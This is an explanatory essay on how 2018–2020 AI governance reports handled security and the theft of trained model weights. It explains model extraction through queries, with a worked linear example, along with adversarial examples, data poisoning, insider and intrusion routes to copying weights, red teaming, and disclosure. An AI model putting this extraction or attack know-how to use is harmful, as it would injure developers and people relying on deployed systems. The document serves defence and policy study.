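# How AI governance reports of 2018 to 2020 treated security and the theft of AI models

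## What were these reports, and what does it mean to steal an AI model?

AI governance studies how people should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence through laws, company policies, professional norms and agreements between states. AI safety, a related technical field, studies how to build systems that do what their makers intend. Much of the early vocabulary of AI governance comes from three documents written by overlapping groups of researchers between February 2018 and April 2020. All three discuss security in some form, but the theft of trained AI models comes up mostly in passing.

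### The three documents

The earliest report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), is about crime, terrorism and repression. It covers how people might use AI to harm others on purpose and what could stop them, and is limited to technology that already existed or looked plausible within five years. It has 100 pages and 26 authors from 14 institutions (Cussins, 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*). Five of those institutions appear on the cover: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which both study very large risks; the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington; the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group; and OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory. Two authors worked at Endgame, a cybersecurity company.

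The Malicious Use report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of the Oxford institute and Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre chaired it. The 36 listed participants included Ross Anderson, a well-known security engineer at Cambridge. On the first day, experts gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and the participants then split into groups to discuss attacks and then defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which measures looked useful and tractable, which set the report's focus. The workshop ran under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot tell who argued for or against a measure. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) says the joint work behind the report took almost a year.

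*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was intended for AI researchers and companies, as well as legislators, civil servants, regulators, security researchers and educators. The report also reached people outside the field. The Centre for the Governance of AI's page for it lists the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters among hundreds of news providers that covered it.

Allan Dafoe, one of the 26, was meanwhile writing a very different document. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) lays out a long list of research questions about advanced AI, on topics from inequality to great-power war. Dafoe finished a first draft in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018, as head of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a new group inside the Oxford institute. He put the group's size at "almost a dozen" in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, given while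 he was still working on the agenda. The agenda is written for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who put extreme risks first (p. 2). Dafoe warns them not to expect strong advice about what to work on (p. 3), so it would be a mistake to read his questions as proposals.

The last of the three, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), responds to a complaint common by then, that AI companies had published plenty of ethical principles but nobody outside could check whether they followed them. Its proposed remedy is the "verifiable claim", a statement precise enough to be false, for which people can offer evidence. The report has 59 authors with 30 affiliations, and its recommendations are for AI developers, funders, standards bodies and governments.

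It too began with a workshop, in San Francisco in April 2019, with 35 listed attendees from universities, industry laboratories and civil society. The original topic was trust in AI development as a whole. According to the first appendix, the lead authors narrowed it to verifiable claims as reviewers' comments came in, to "stay in our lane". Experts in each area drafted the subsection on their own subject, so the report's coverage of security depended a good deal on which experts had joined. According to a note on the title page, only the five lead authors necessarily endorse the whole report.

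The documents' contributors overlap considerably. Ten people wrote for both the Malicious Use report and the verifiable-claims report: Brundage, Avin, Haydn Belfield, Helen Toner, Jack Clark, Peter Eckersley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Paul Scharre, Carrick Flynn and Dafoe. Ten people also attended both workshops, though not quite the same ten. Dafoe thanks seven of his Malicious Use co-authors in the first footnote of his agenda, and on page 42 he recommends their joint report as reading on near-term security. Brundage moved from the Oxford institute to OpenAI between his two reports. The Oxford and Cambridge centres, OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security appear in both author lists, while Google, Intel, the RAND Corporation and the Partnership on AI (a membership body for companies and non-profits) appear only in the 2020 list. The three documents are therefore not independent, and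 a problem missing from all of them is closer to one omission than to three.

### What a developer has that someone could take

The AI models these researchers had in mind are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable settings. Such a model can be written as *y = f(x; w)*, where *x* is the input, such as a photograph, and *y* is the output, such as a name. The function *f* is the model's structure, which programmers write as code. The settings, *w*, are the weights, which are numbers the model learns in training. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is worthless. Afterwards they hold everything the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model.

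The weights are therefore the most obvious target, but a developer also has training code, which is separate from the code for running the finished model, and training data, which may be private or expensive to collect. It may also have unpublished methods for making training work. Brundage and colleagues point out on page 87 of the Malicious Use report that many groups publish an algorithm's source code but leave out the hyperparameters, the settings that a programmer chooses before training starts. Someone who downloads such code may spend a long time getting it to do anything useful.

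Weight theft is the copying of a model's weights without permission, through an intrusion, an insider or stolen hardware. Weights attract thieves because they cost much more to produce than to copy. Brundage and colleagues note in the verifiable-claims report that training a system takes more computing than running it. The developer has also paid for the data, the staff and the failed attempts, while copying the resulting file costs next to nothing. The word "theft" can mislead a little, because the owner usually still has the model afterwards and may never learn that a second copy exists.

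### How a capability gets out

Theft is only one way an AI capability can leave the organisation that built it, and in 2018 it was not the one most people thought about. Most research was published openly, often with source code, and Dafoe wrote on page 42 of his agenda that "Basic AI R&D is currently conducted in the open". No general-purpose language model was yet a major product. The AI services that companies sold online did narrower jobs, such as recognising images or judging whether a customer review was positive.

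Publication, then, was the main route. Brundage and colleagues describe a scale of openness on pages 87 and 88 of the Malicious Use report, which runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of a program in nearly plain language), to source code, trained models and tutorials. The less a group shares, the more skill and computing power others need to get the same result, and if a group publishes its model's weights, no one needs to steal them.

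In independent reproduction, another team reads the paper, or just sees the demonstration, and builds its own version without the developer's help. Its weights are different but do much the same job, and the team has generally broken no law. The Malicious Use report says on page 17 that other people reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks.

Model extraction falls somewhere between reproduction and theft. It means building a copy of a model, or inferring its parameters, from its answers to many queries, without access to the developer's computers. Suppose, for example, that the model is only a weighted sum, *y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b*. An outsider sets every input to zero, and the answer is *b*. The outsider then sets *x₁* to one and leaves the rest at zero. The answer is *w₁ + b*, and subtracting *b* gives *w₁*. Doing the same for each of the other inputs recovers every parameter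 exactly, after *n* + 1 queries in total. Real models are far more complicated, and extraction usually produces an imitation that agrees with the original on most inputs. This is still a problem for what Brundage and colleagues call central access, in which customers use a model over a network while the provider keeps the model itself. They concede on page 90 that extraction may still give bad actors the underlying technology. Related attacks target the training data. Model inversion reconstructs some of the data from the model's answers, and membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in it.

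Stealing a model's weights, in the strict sense, requires access to where they are stored. An outsider can break into the network, an employee can leave with a copy, or someone can take the machine or chip that holds the model.

These distinctions matter in practice because each defence protects against so few of the threats. Limiting the number of queries slows extraction but doesn't stop an employee from copying the model onto a portable drive. A well-guarded server keeps intruders out, but a rival with a good research team can recreate the model from the paper without breaking in. Withholding the paper protects the method only as long as nobody copies the files.

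### Three meanings of "security"

The word "security" causes more trouble than any of the technical terms. In these documents it covers at least three different jobs.

The Malicious Use report is mainly about protecting people from attacks that use AI. Brundage and colleagues divide these attacks into digital (automated hacking, or fraudulent emails tailored to each victim), physical (drones that carry explosives) and political (surveillance and propaganda). In these cases the AI usually works as its makers designed it, and the victim is someone other than its makers.

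Protecting a deployed AI system from manipulation is a separate problem, in which the system itself is the target. Page 17 of the same report describes adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs so that the model will misclassify them, and data poisoning, in which an attacker slips material into the training data so that the model later makes mistakes. An adversarial image of a stop sign, with only a few pixels altered, can make a self-driving car misidentify the sign, though a person would see nothing odd.

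Then there is the protection of the developer's own models and research from theft.

A company that sells a face-recognition model for office doors could face three different security problems. First, a customer could mount the model on a drone and use it to pick one person out of a crowd, which is close to an example on page 21 of the Malicious Use report. This is an attack that uses AI, and the company's main defence is to be careful about whom it sells to and on what terms. Second, an intruder could wear patterned glasses that make the model mistake them for the chief executive. This is manipulation, and the company has to respond by training and testing the model better. Third, someone could copy the weights, and perhaps the training photographs, from the company's server. This is theft, and the doors would keep working as before. The defence is ordinary computer security, which means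 controlling who can reach the files and recording who does.

A company could do excellent work on one of these problems and still be exposed to the others. A model that no pair of glasses can fool is just as easy to copy as any other. Where the problems are connected, it is mostly because theft makes the others worse. A thief who has the weights can use a private machine to search for a pattern that fools the model, and no one will notice thousands of failed attempts. The thief can also pass the model to a drone builder whom the company would have turned away.

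The documents do not keep these meanings apart. On page 53 of the Malicious Use report, Brundage and colleagues give their reasons for caring about cybersecurity in a single paragraph. Hackers can do more damage now that computers control things like cars; a successful attack on an AI system can give the attacker its algorithms and trained models, or a social network's face-recognition datasets; and AI will let skilled attackers reach many more victims. They conclude that cybersecurity must be a priority. That conclusion is sensible, but the reasons call for different work by different people, and a reader could agree with all of them without asking who should protect the model weights.

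Brundage and colleagues discuss the theft of data and the theft of models together in section 4.1 of the verifiable-claims report. Their example is the secure enclave, a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from whoever runs the machine. Some iPhones use one to store the data for unlocking the phone by face. This is another case of face recognition, but here the aim is to protect the phone owner's privacy.

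Dafoe mostly uses "security" in yet another way, to mean the security of states. Section 6 of his agenda is titled "International Security", and on page 43 he asks when governments might "securitize" AI research, that is, treat it as a matter of national security. A government that did so would presumably also want to keep the weights secure, but his questions in that section are mainly about state control and rivalry between countries.

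### Words from computer security

Some of the vocabulary in these reports comes from computer network security. Red teaming, for example, means having a team attack one's own system to find its weaknesses. The attackers work within limits to avoid lasting damage, and sometimes a "blue team" tries to fend them off.

Responsible disclosure is the custom of reporting a flaw in someone else's product privately to the affected party, and publishing it only after there has been time to fix it. The custom exists because of what security researchers call zero-days, flaws that are not yet public, so defenders have had zero days to prepare for an attack that uses them.

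A bounty is a payment to outsiders who find and report a flaw. Brundage and colleagues note on page 84 of the Malicious Use report that responsible disclosure alone relies on goodwill and reputation. A bounty adds a financial incentive.

All of these are ways to find flaws, and a company could in principle use any of them to test the protection of its weights. For example, a red team might spend a week trying to copy a model off the company's own servers. If it succeeded, the company would know that a thief could do the same, but it would still have to fix the servers.

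## Which cybersecurity practices did the 2018 Malicious Use report want AI to adopt?

In the third of its four recommendations, the Malicious Use report urges the AI community to look for best practices in fields "with more mature methods for addressing dual-use concerns", such as computer security, and to import the ones that fit (p. 52). A dual-use technology is one that people can turn to good or harmful ends. Computer security had dealt with deliberate attacks for decades. The report gives one example of a practice to import, red teaming, which the workshop participants considered clearly valuable.

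The report develops the idea on pages 53 and 54, under "Learning from and with the Cybersecurity Community", the first of its four priority areas for research. It starts with three reasons for concern (more machinery under computer control, theft from AI systems, and attacks on a larger scale), but gives an example of a real attack only for the first. Hackers stopped a Jeep on a busy highway, and later worked out how to make it accelerate and how to steer it. For theft, the report offers only imagined cases, such as the compromise of an algorithm that analyses satellite images.

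The 2018 Malicious Use report concludes that best practices from cybersecurity "must be ported over wherever applicable to AI systems". It then lists six practices much more tentatively, as topics for research to be put into practice "as appropriate": red teaming, formal verification, responsible disclosure, forecasting, security tools and secure hardware. Red teaming is the only one it says AI developers should make a priority, especially in critical systems. The other five entries are questions. Appendix B adds more questions and a seventh topic, bounties for AI flaws, but has no entry on forecasting.

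The Malicious Use report explains on page 50 that it deliberately draws attention to areas worth investigating instead of making specific proposals that might not be viable. It asks whether bounties and a disclosure procedure would make sense for AI but does not recommend them, so it is wrong to cite it as doing so.

### Red teaming and forecasting

A red team at a bank might send staff fake emails until someone gives up a password, use the password to reach the payments server, and then tell the bank how it got there. On page 80, Brundage and colleagues pick out two areas of AI that could use such exercises. One is hacking with the help of AI. Many of their worries about it were still hypothetical, and a staged attack would show how much skill it takes. They propose an exercise modelled on the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated hacking systems held by the US defence research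 agency DARPA, but with a wider range of attacks, including tricks on people.

The other area is adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs and training data that make models fail. Researchers had written many papers on it, but systematic testing of real-world systems had "only just begun". A competition at a 2017 machine-learning conference was one early effort. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a researcher who beats a defence cannot easily tell whether the attack is strong or the copy of the defence is poor. Contestants therefore submitted attacks and defences separately, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. They scored attacks by how often they fooled the defences, and defences by how many images they still classified correctly.

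On pages 80 and 81, the Malicious Use report raises practical doubts about red teaming. AI systems may have too many weak points for a team to find most of the serious ones. It was also unclear who should run the exercises and what incentive they would have to do so, and sharing the lessons with other organisations could also teach attackers.

The Malicious Use report raises forecasting in one question and doesn't discuss it further. In ordinary security, analysts study how often people discover and exploit new flaws, and use the trends to decide how defenders should respond. The report asks whether "white-hat" experts, who hack to help defenders, could predict how AI would improve cyberattacks, and whether closer tracking of AI progress would leave more time to prepare. It names no obstacle there, though a footnote on page 16 acknowledges that nobody had comprehensively tracked AI performance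 across different tasks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had started to do so, and the report's graph of image-recognition errors comes from that project.

One of the report's own forecasts is a scenario on page 25 in which neural networks improve fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it fail. Large companies benefit first. Then criminals use the same method to spread ransomware, and tens of millions of people have to pay to get their data back. Andy Patel of the security company F-Secure was less worried. In SecurityWeek's March 2018 article *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, he pointed out that defenders would have the same fuzzers and predicted that "things will probably look the same as they do now". His reply is fair for well-defended systems, but it applies less to the victims in the scenario, who mostly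 own old phones and household devices that nobody updates.

### Proving that a model behaves

Formal verification can show that no flaws remain, at least for properties that someone has managed to write down exactly, whereas red teams and fuzzers can only find flaws. An engineer states the property mathematically (for example, that no program can read another program's memory) and proves that the code satisfies it for every possible input, usually with software that checks each step.

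Brundage and colleagues point to two successes on page 81: the seL4 microkernel, which is the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler that translates programs into machine code. Both took enormous effort. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its makers added one feature, redoing the proofs took around a person-year.

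The Malicious Use report lists three things one might want to prove about an AI system: that its internal processes achieve the goals its makers set, that those goals stay the same when adversaries try to change them, and that there is a limit to how far adversarial inputs can deceive it. There was "substantial skepticism" about this at the workshop because modern AI systems are so complex. The appendix adds that it is often hard to say in advance exactly what an AI system should do, and that the number of possible states to check explodes as a system grows. It looked more feasible to verify parts, such as the hardware, the security protocols around a model, or a single property of an image classifier.

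A very simple classifier illustrates that last kind of proof. Suppose a model adds up weighted pixel values, *s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b*, and outputs "stop sign" when *s* is above zero. An attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The worst attack changes every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). With 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the drop is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Changes too small to notice can therefore stop the model from recognizing a stop sign that scores 0.8, but no change of that size can do so for one that scores 1.2. This is a proof because it covers every attack within the limit, including those that nobody has tried.

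Real networks have many layers, and their artificial neurons often switch on or off depending on the input. With *n* such neurons, up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off are possible. Verification programs therefore calculate rough limits on the output and split the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose to give an answer.

Verification programs have become good at checking small neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but they still call neural-network verification "an open problem". The largest network had 138 million parameters, and most had far fewer. One set of problems used vision transformers, which are related in design to today's language models, but its proposers shrank them to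 under 80,000 parameters each because full-sized ones are so hard to verify.

Language models have billions of parameters. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, note that people generally consider sound verification of such models infeasible, and they offer a narrower guarantee. Their program takes one prompt and explores the model's possible responses, the most probable first, while a fixed test marks each finished response as acceptable or not. If responses with 60% of the total probability have passed, 10% have failed, and the program hasn't reached the rest, the chance of an acceptable response is certainly between 60% and 90%. They computed such bounds for five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each result holds only for that prompt and test, and they concede that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, which is one of the obstacles from 2018.

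So far, the sceptics at the workshop have been right about whole AI systems. But Donaldson thinks the outlook for ordinary software changed in late 2025, when AI models became so good at writing formal proofs that projects which once took enormous effort might soon become mainstream. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. AI also helps with the verification of neural networks. In two months, two people used Anthropic's Claude Code to write the program that came second in the 2026 competition.

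Donaldson now works on Keystone, a project to build formally verified infrastructure for running language models. This is close to the 2018 idea of verifying the parts around a model when the model itself can't be verified. Keystone might also make the weights harder to steal, depending on which properties the team proves.

### A flaw in an image classifier

Responsible disclosure seemed the easiest practice to borrow. Brundage and colleagues count it among the "low hanging fruit" for defenders, at least where critical systems use machine learning (pages 61 and 62). They also suggest that existing procedures might already cover adversarial examples in the wild (page 89). But some of their questions on page 83 are hard to answer.

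An ordinary flaw, for comparison, might be in a car's camera software, which sets aside 256 characters for an image file's name and never checks the length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker can use to take control of the program. A researcher notices and tells the manufacturer, whose engineers find the faulty line, add a length check and send out an update. The researcher then publishes the flaw. By then the fix handles every overlong name, and only owners who haven't updated are at risk.

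If the researcher instead finds a sticker that makes the car's classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, it still makes sense to tell the manufacturer before telling the public, because the cars are on the road. The engineers can reproduce the error with the same image and weights.

The Malicious Use report leaves open whom else the researcher should notify and how far ahead. The manufacturer may have bought the model from a supplier, which may have built it on a published algorithm. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and companies coordinate disclosures, later issued a notice about this type of error. It called the error "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and warned that an attacker who can interact with such a model can always fool it. Taken literally, this means that everyone who trains classifiers in the standard way is affected.

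The engineers then find no faulty line of code, because the code multiplies and adds as its programmers intended. The mistake comes from many weights that each contribute a little, as in the stop-sign sum above. The engineers could train the system to reject this particular sticker, but a slightly different one might work. They could retrain it on many kinds of altered signs, but that takes computing time and can make it worse at reading clean ones. The Malicious Use report anticipated these problems, asking what the equivalent of "patching" would be for AI and how to trade off resources, accuracy and robustness.

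Figures from Ladner and colleagues show how steep that trade-off can be. One set of competition problems used networks that a researcher had trained to be provably robust on small photographs. The network trained for attacks that change each pixel by at most 2/255 classified 83.5% of clean photographs correctly, and provably kept the right answer under attack for 66.0%. When the same design was trained for changes four times as large, those figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. No car maker would accept such results. A car maker would probably do better to leave the model alone and change the car, for instance by checking the camera's reading against a map, which limits the damage but doesn't fix the flaw.

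It is also unclear when to publish, because a complete fix may never come and the sticker, or the method for designing it, may work on other companies' models. The Malicious Use report asks on page 83 whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would make private disclosure of each new flaw unnecessary. This seems right for the general weakness, which researchers have described in print since 2013, but it is a poor reason to publish a working sticker while cars that misread it are on the road. Private notice therefore carries over well from software to AI, but the expectation that it will lead to a fix mostly does not, except where the flaw in an AI product is an ordinary programming mistake, such as the overlong file name.

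Bug bounties have the same problem. The 2018 Malicious Use report asked whether existing bounty schemes would extend to AI, whether anyone should encourage companies to offer them, and whether governments or charities could pay for reports of flaws in open-source and academic software when the vendor can't or won't. In the example, the manufacturer could pay the researcher for the sticker, but if it also paid for every variation, the payments might never end.

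### What became of AI flaw disclosure

Security researchers took up the 2018 report's questions within a few years. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, considered what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, argued that machine learning flaws often differ fundamentally from software flaws.

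The standard catalogue of software weaknesses now has a category for the stop-sign problem, in which products fail to handle inputs that someone has altered to fool automated recognition. GCVE's *CWE-1039* page lists, for example, a flaw in the Snort detection engine in several Cisco products that could let an attacker bypass the policies on an affected system. Such a catalogue works well for flaws in particular products but is less useful for a weakness that nearly every classifier shares.

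Coordinated disclosure for AI was still a proposal in 2025. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would send reports to subscribers. Meta, for example, would receive any report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model. The paper also recommends legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

AI companies now accept flaw reports, some through bounty platforms, but the arrangements are patchy. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know that the companies' reporting channels existed, and some people posted their findings on social media instead. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have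 the same flaw, so a researcher who finds a widespread problem has to report it many times.

Longpre and colleagues judge that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" software flaw reporting. With advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they built a form that can send one report to many recipients. The form addresses whom to tell about a flaw, but someone still has to work out how to repair the model.

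### Security tools

Programmers have long had tools, such as fuzzers, that look for flaws in code as it is written and tested. Brundage and colleagues imagine four counterparts for AI (p. 84), which would generate adversarial data, analyse classification errors, suggest ways to make a model more robust, and detect attempts to extract it or scan it for weaknesses. They hope that testing AI systems for common security problems could become standard (p. 54). They name no particular obstacle, but they allow that perhaps no such tools should be developed.

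Researchers now have good tools of the first kind. When a verification program finds that a classifier breaks its robustness property, it produces an adversarial example, an input that proves the violation. ACT, a program from the University of New South Wales that came tenth of 13 in the 2026 competition, combines verification with fuzzing. According to its makers' description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, ACT alters many test inputs at once, runs the network on them and checks each result against the property. It also compares real runs with the limits it has calculated, to catch bugs in the verifier. This matters because several verifiers in the competition gave wrong answers.

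Such tools need an exact property to check, and a general-purpose language model rarely has one. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the move from simple classifiers to language models has made attacks and defences harder to define, solve and evaluate. Researchers have largely made the 2018 idea work for image classifiers, but it is much harder to say what a standard security test would measure for the models most people now use.

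### How security practitioners reacted in 2018

A March 2018 SecurityWeek article collected responses from people who worked in security, mostly at companies that sold it, including Hyrum Anderson of Endgame, a co-author of the report. He thought the industry understood that attackers could evade its models, but that fewer of its data scientists considered how someone might misuse a product, for instance by triggering so many false alarms that analysts couldn't keep up. Endgame followed three rules: limit what the AI can do on a customer's computer, limit and check the data it takes in, and probe the finished model for blind spots before and after deployment. The last rule is a modest form of red teaming, so at least one company was already doing what Recommendation 3 asked for.

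Others disagreed with the report, mostly on other points. Joshua Saxe of Sophos pointed out that it left out attacks that use machine learning to identify people in anonymous data. Steve Grobman of McAfee wanted more effort to understand how bad actors could use AI, and less to limit progress in the field. Chris Roberts of Acalvio said of regulation, "God help us if policy makers get involved". Thomas Dullien, a mathematician at Google, doubted that anyone can tell in advance whether research is dual-use.

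None of the people in the article objected to red teaming, flaw disclosure or security tools, and none mentioned model theft. The journalist chose the quotations, so this is weak evidence of what the profession thought, but it fits with what happened next. Belfield later wrote in *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* that cybersecurity experts welcomed the report. His list of encouraging developments since the report includes attention from the House of Lords and OpenAI's decision to withhold details of a language model, but none of the cybersecurity practices.

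### Which security problem each practice addresses

The practices can be sorted by whether they protect the public, deployed systems or the developer's own models.

| Practice | Status in 2018 | Whom or what it mainly protects | Use against model theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Recommended | Deployed systems, and people facing AI-assisted hacking | Only if the team attacks the developer's own servers |
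| Formal verification | Question | Deployed systems | Indirect, through verified hardware and protocols |
| Flaw disclosure | Question | Deployed systems | Only if the flaw exposes the model |
| Bounties | Question, in Appendix B only | Deployed systems | Only if the flaw exposes the model |
| Forecasting | Question | People facing AI-assisted attacks | Little |
| Security tools | Question | Deployed systems | One of the four would detect extraction |
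| Secure hardware | Question | The developer's models | Direct, since it could prevent copying |

Most of the list is about deployed systems or the public, though this may be too narrow a reading of the report. A footnote on page 52 defines red teaming as attacks on an organisation's "systems and practices", which would include the servers where a laboratory keeps its model weights. A developer that adopted all ordinary cybersecurity practices would also have protected its models without AI-specific advice.

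Brundage and colleagues give three reasons for caring about cybersecurity, and one of them includes the theft of trained models. But they suggest that red teams focus on AI-assisted hacking and adversarial inputs, and their questions about disclosure concern flaws in models already in use. Only secure hardware and the detection of model extraction address theft directly, and the report raises both only as questions.

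## What did the Malicious Use report say about stealing models?

Brundage and colleagues mention the theft or copying of AI models in about ten places in their 2018 report, but they don't give the subject its own section. Most mentions are a sentence or two long and are part of an argument about another topic, such as drones, publication or cloud services.

### Theft as a threat

The Malicious Use report mentions model extraction on page 26, as the last item in a list of possible digital attacks. It does not suggest who would want the model or why, and does not return to the attack in its analysis of digital security on pages 31 to 37.

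The Malicious Use report includes a story about an intrusion. The administrator of a security robot opens an infected brochure about model trains, and malware copies her password, which someone will soon buy (pp. 24–25). The robot recognises staff by their faces, so the buyer could presumably copy any models and photographs it holds, but in the story the buyer only wants to control the robot.

The Malicious Use report mentions the cost of training on page 42, in a discussion of physical attacks. Anyone could download software for navigation or face detection and put it on a drone. The large classifiers in big companies' data centres were expensive to train and much harder to get, and Brundage and colleagues suspect that malicious actors would be tempted to build on them. This comes close to an argument for guarding the weights, but they conclude that such models might be a "point of control",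 and the part of Appendix B that discusses this is mainly about the terms on which outsiders may use the models.

On page 53, the Malicious Use report comes closest to treating the theft of a trained model as a harm in itself, because it includes such theft in one of its three reasons for making cybersecurity a priority. Neither of its examples clearly involves a stolen model. In one, a thief breaks into a social network and takes datasets. The other is the "compromise" of a satellite-image algorithm, which could just as well mean that someone tampered with it.

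The Malicious Use report also asks whether developers could share some results only with organisations that meet certain criteria, such as "effective information security" (p. 55), and suggests that members of such a group might agree to random inspections (p. 91). This is the report's only idea under which an organisation would have to show that it can keep AI research safe. However, the requirement applies to the recipients, and the report does not specify what would count as effective.

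Finally, theft is a weakness of central access. Besides extraction, the Malicious Use report warns on page 90 that concentrating AI services in a few organisations may increase the danger of "malicious use at those organizations", including by insiders. Security engineers use "insider threat" both for employees who abuse a system and for those who copy its secrets, but this warning is about abuse, and the report never describes an employee who leaves with the weights.

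### Espionage on page 59

The Malicious Use report discusses espionage only once, in a chapter on the medium-term balance between attackers and defenders. It expects developers and regulators to increasingly restrict access to powerful AI. But it argues that limiting the spread of code is unlikely to succeed fully on its own, because some people will not comply and because determined attackers with enough money and staff "can use espionage to obtain such code". The report says that more secure systems, responsible disclosure and better-informed policymakers can probably reduce the risk from "less capable actors".

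The argument is correct that limits on publication will not keep code from everyone if a spy can get it. But hardly any security measure succeeds fully, so this is no reason to ignore espionage. The Malicious Use report still considers how to deal with imperfect compliance, the other obstacle in the same sentence. It asks, for example, how researchers could adopt reviews before publication without regulation (p. 89). It could also have asked how much harder a laboratory can make espionage, and at what cost.

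Dealing with less capable attackers separately is also difficult, because a stolen model can change hands. A state could pass it to an armed group, or one of the state's contractors could leak it. The Malicious Use report describes similar spread in its ransomware scenario, where criminals adopt a hacking method a year or two after large companies do (p. 25). Stolen weights are also more useful than stolen code to a group with little money, because the group can use them at once without paying for training. So keeping well-resourced thieves out also protects against people who could never have carried out the theft themselves.

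There is still a good case for the authors' choice, at least in 2018. A university laboratory has little chance of stopping a determined intelligence service, and precautions slow research even when they fail. A state could often get the same capability lawfully by reading the paper and hiring good people, since other groups reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks (p. 17). And some of the most worrying attacks may come from small groups and individuals (p. 38), most of whom can't run a spying operation.

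The strength of this case depends on how long the thief would need to rebuild the work without stealing it. Suppose better security cuts the chance of a successful theft from 50% to 20%. If the thief could otherwise rebuild the work from published papers in three weeks, the extra security adds an average delay of 0.3 × 21 days, or about six days. If rebuilding would take two years, the average delay is 0.3 × 24 months, or about seven months. Most AI research in 2018 resembled the three-week case, so the report's inference was reasonable for that research. It was already weaker for the costly cloud models on page 42, and it becomes weaker still as training costs rise and developers publish less.

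### A chip that prevents copying

The most direct proposal against weight theft came up at the Oxford workshop, where participants discussed security features for AI chips. Brundage and colleagues write on page 85 that it may be possible to build a chip from which nobody can copy a trained model unless the chip first deletes the original. Besides preventing theft, they wanted to make it possible to tightly control how many systems of a dangerous kind existed, since models could be moved but not duplicated.

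The Malicious Use report doesn't describe a design, but the idea implies some demanding requirements. Suppose a company wants to move its model from chip A to chip B.

1. The weights must reach chip A without leaving a readable copy behind. If the company trained the model on ordinary servers, it has to erase the weights from all of them, including the backups.
2. While the model runs, chip A must hide the weights from its owner, from other programs and from anyone who measures its power use or radio emissions.
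3. Before the move, chip A must check that chip B is a genuine chip with the same restrictions. Otherwise an ordinary computer could pose as chip B and keep the weights.
4. Chip A encrypts the weights so that only chip B can read them, and then destroys its own copy. Chip B must not run the model until it has proof of this.
5. Chip B must accept the encrypted file only once. Otherwise the company could pass the model on to chip C, load the old file into chip B again and end up with two models.
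6. If someone opens either chip, it must destroy its secret keys before that person can read them.

A single failure could let an unrestricted copy out, and the chip cannot restrict that copy afterwards. A model too large for one chip would need the same guarantees for every chip it runs on and for the connections between them.

If it worked, the chip would make theft much easier to notice. A thief who ordered a transfer would take the only copy, and the company's service would stop. Someone who stole the hardware could still run the model, unless the chip also restricted who could use it, but they could not copy it. The report mentions this benefit on page 86.

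The chip would not stop a customer from imitating the model through queries, a rival from rebuilding it from a paper, or an employee from copying the training code and data. The authors point out that its users would also have to trust the manufacturer, who could build in a weakness. They add that secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones and that, as far as they knew, nobody had developed one for AI. They ask whether policy could encourage people to use such processors despite the price, and whether secure enclaves could work for AI. Some of the authors returned to this subject in 2020.

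### One model and three ways to lose it

Suppose a company runs a large image classifier in its own data centre and sells access over the internet. A customer could copy it through queries, an outsider could break in and copy the weights, or an engineer could walk out with them. This is how the ideas in the 2018 report bear on each route:

| Idea in 2018 | Queries | Intrusion | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
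| Limits on the speed or number of queries (pp. 89, 91) | Slow the attack | No effect | No effect |
| Terms of use (p. 89) | Allow legal action afterwards | No effect | No effect |
| Detection of extraction attempts (p. 84) | Could raise an alarm | No effect | No effect |
| Red teaming (p. 53) | Only if the team tries extraction | Only if the team attacks the company's own servers | Only if the team plays a dishonest employee |
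| Copy-preventing chip (p. 85) | No effect | Protects the weights on the chip, but not other copies | The same, unless the engineer can order transfers |
| Access restrictions and audits in hardware (pp. 54, 85) | Little | Could block or record the copying | Could record it, and block staff without permission |
| Security criteria for recipients of research (pp. 55, 91) | No effect | Protect only copies that the company shares | Protect only copies that the company shares |

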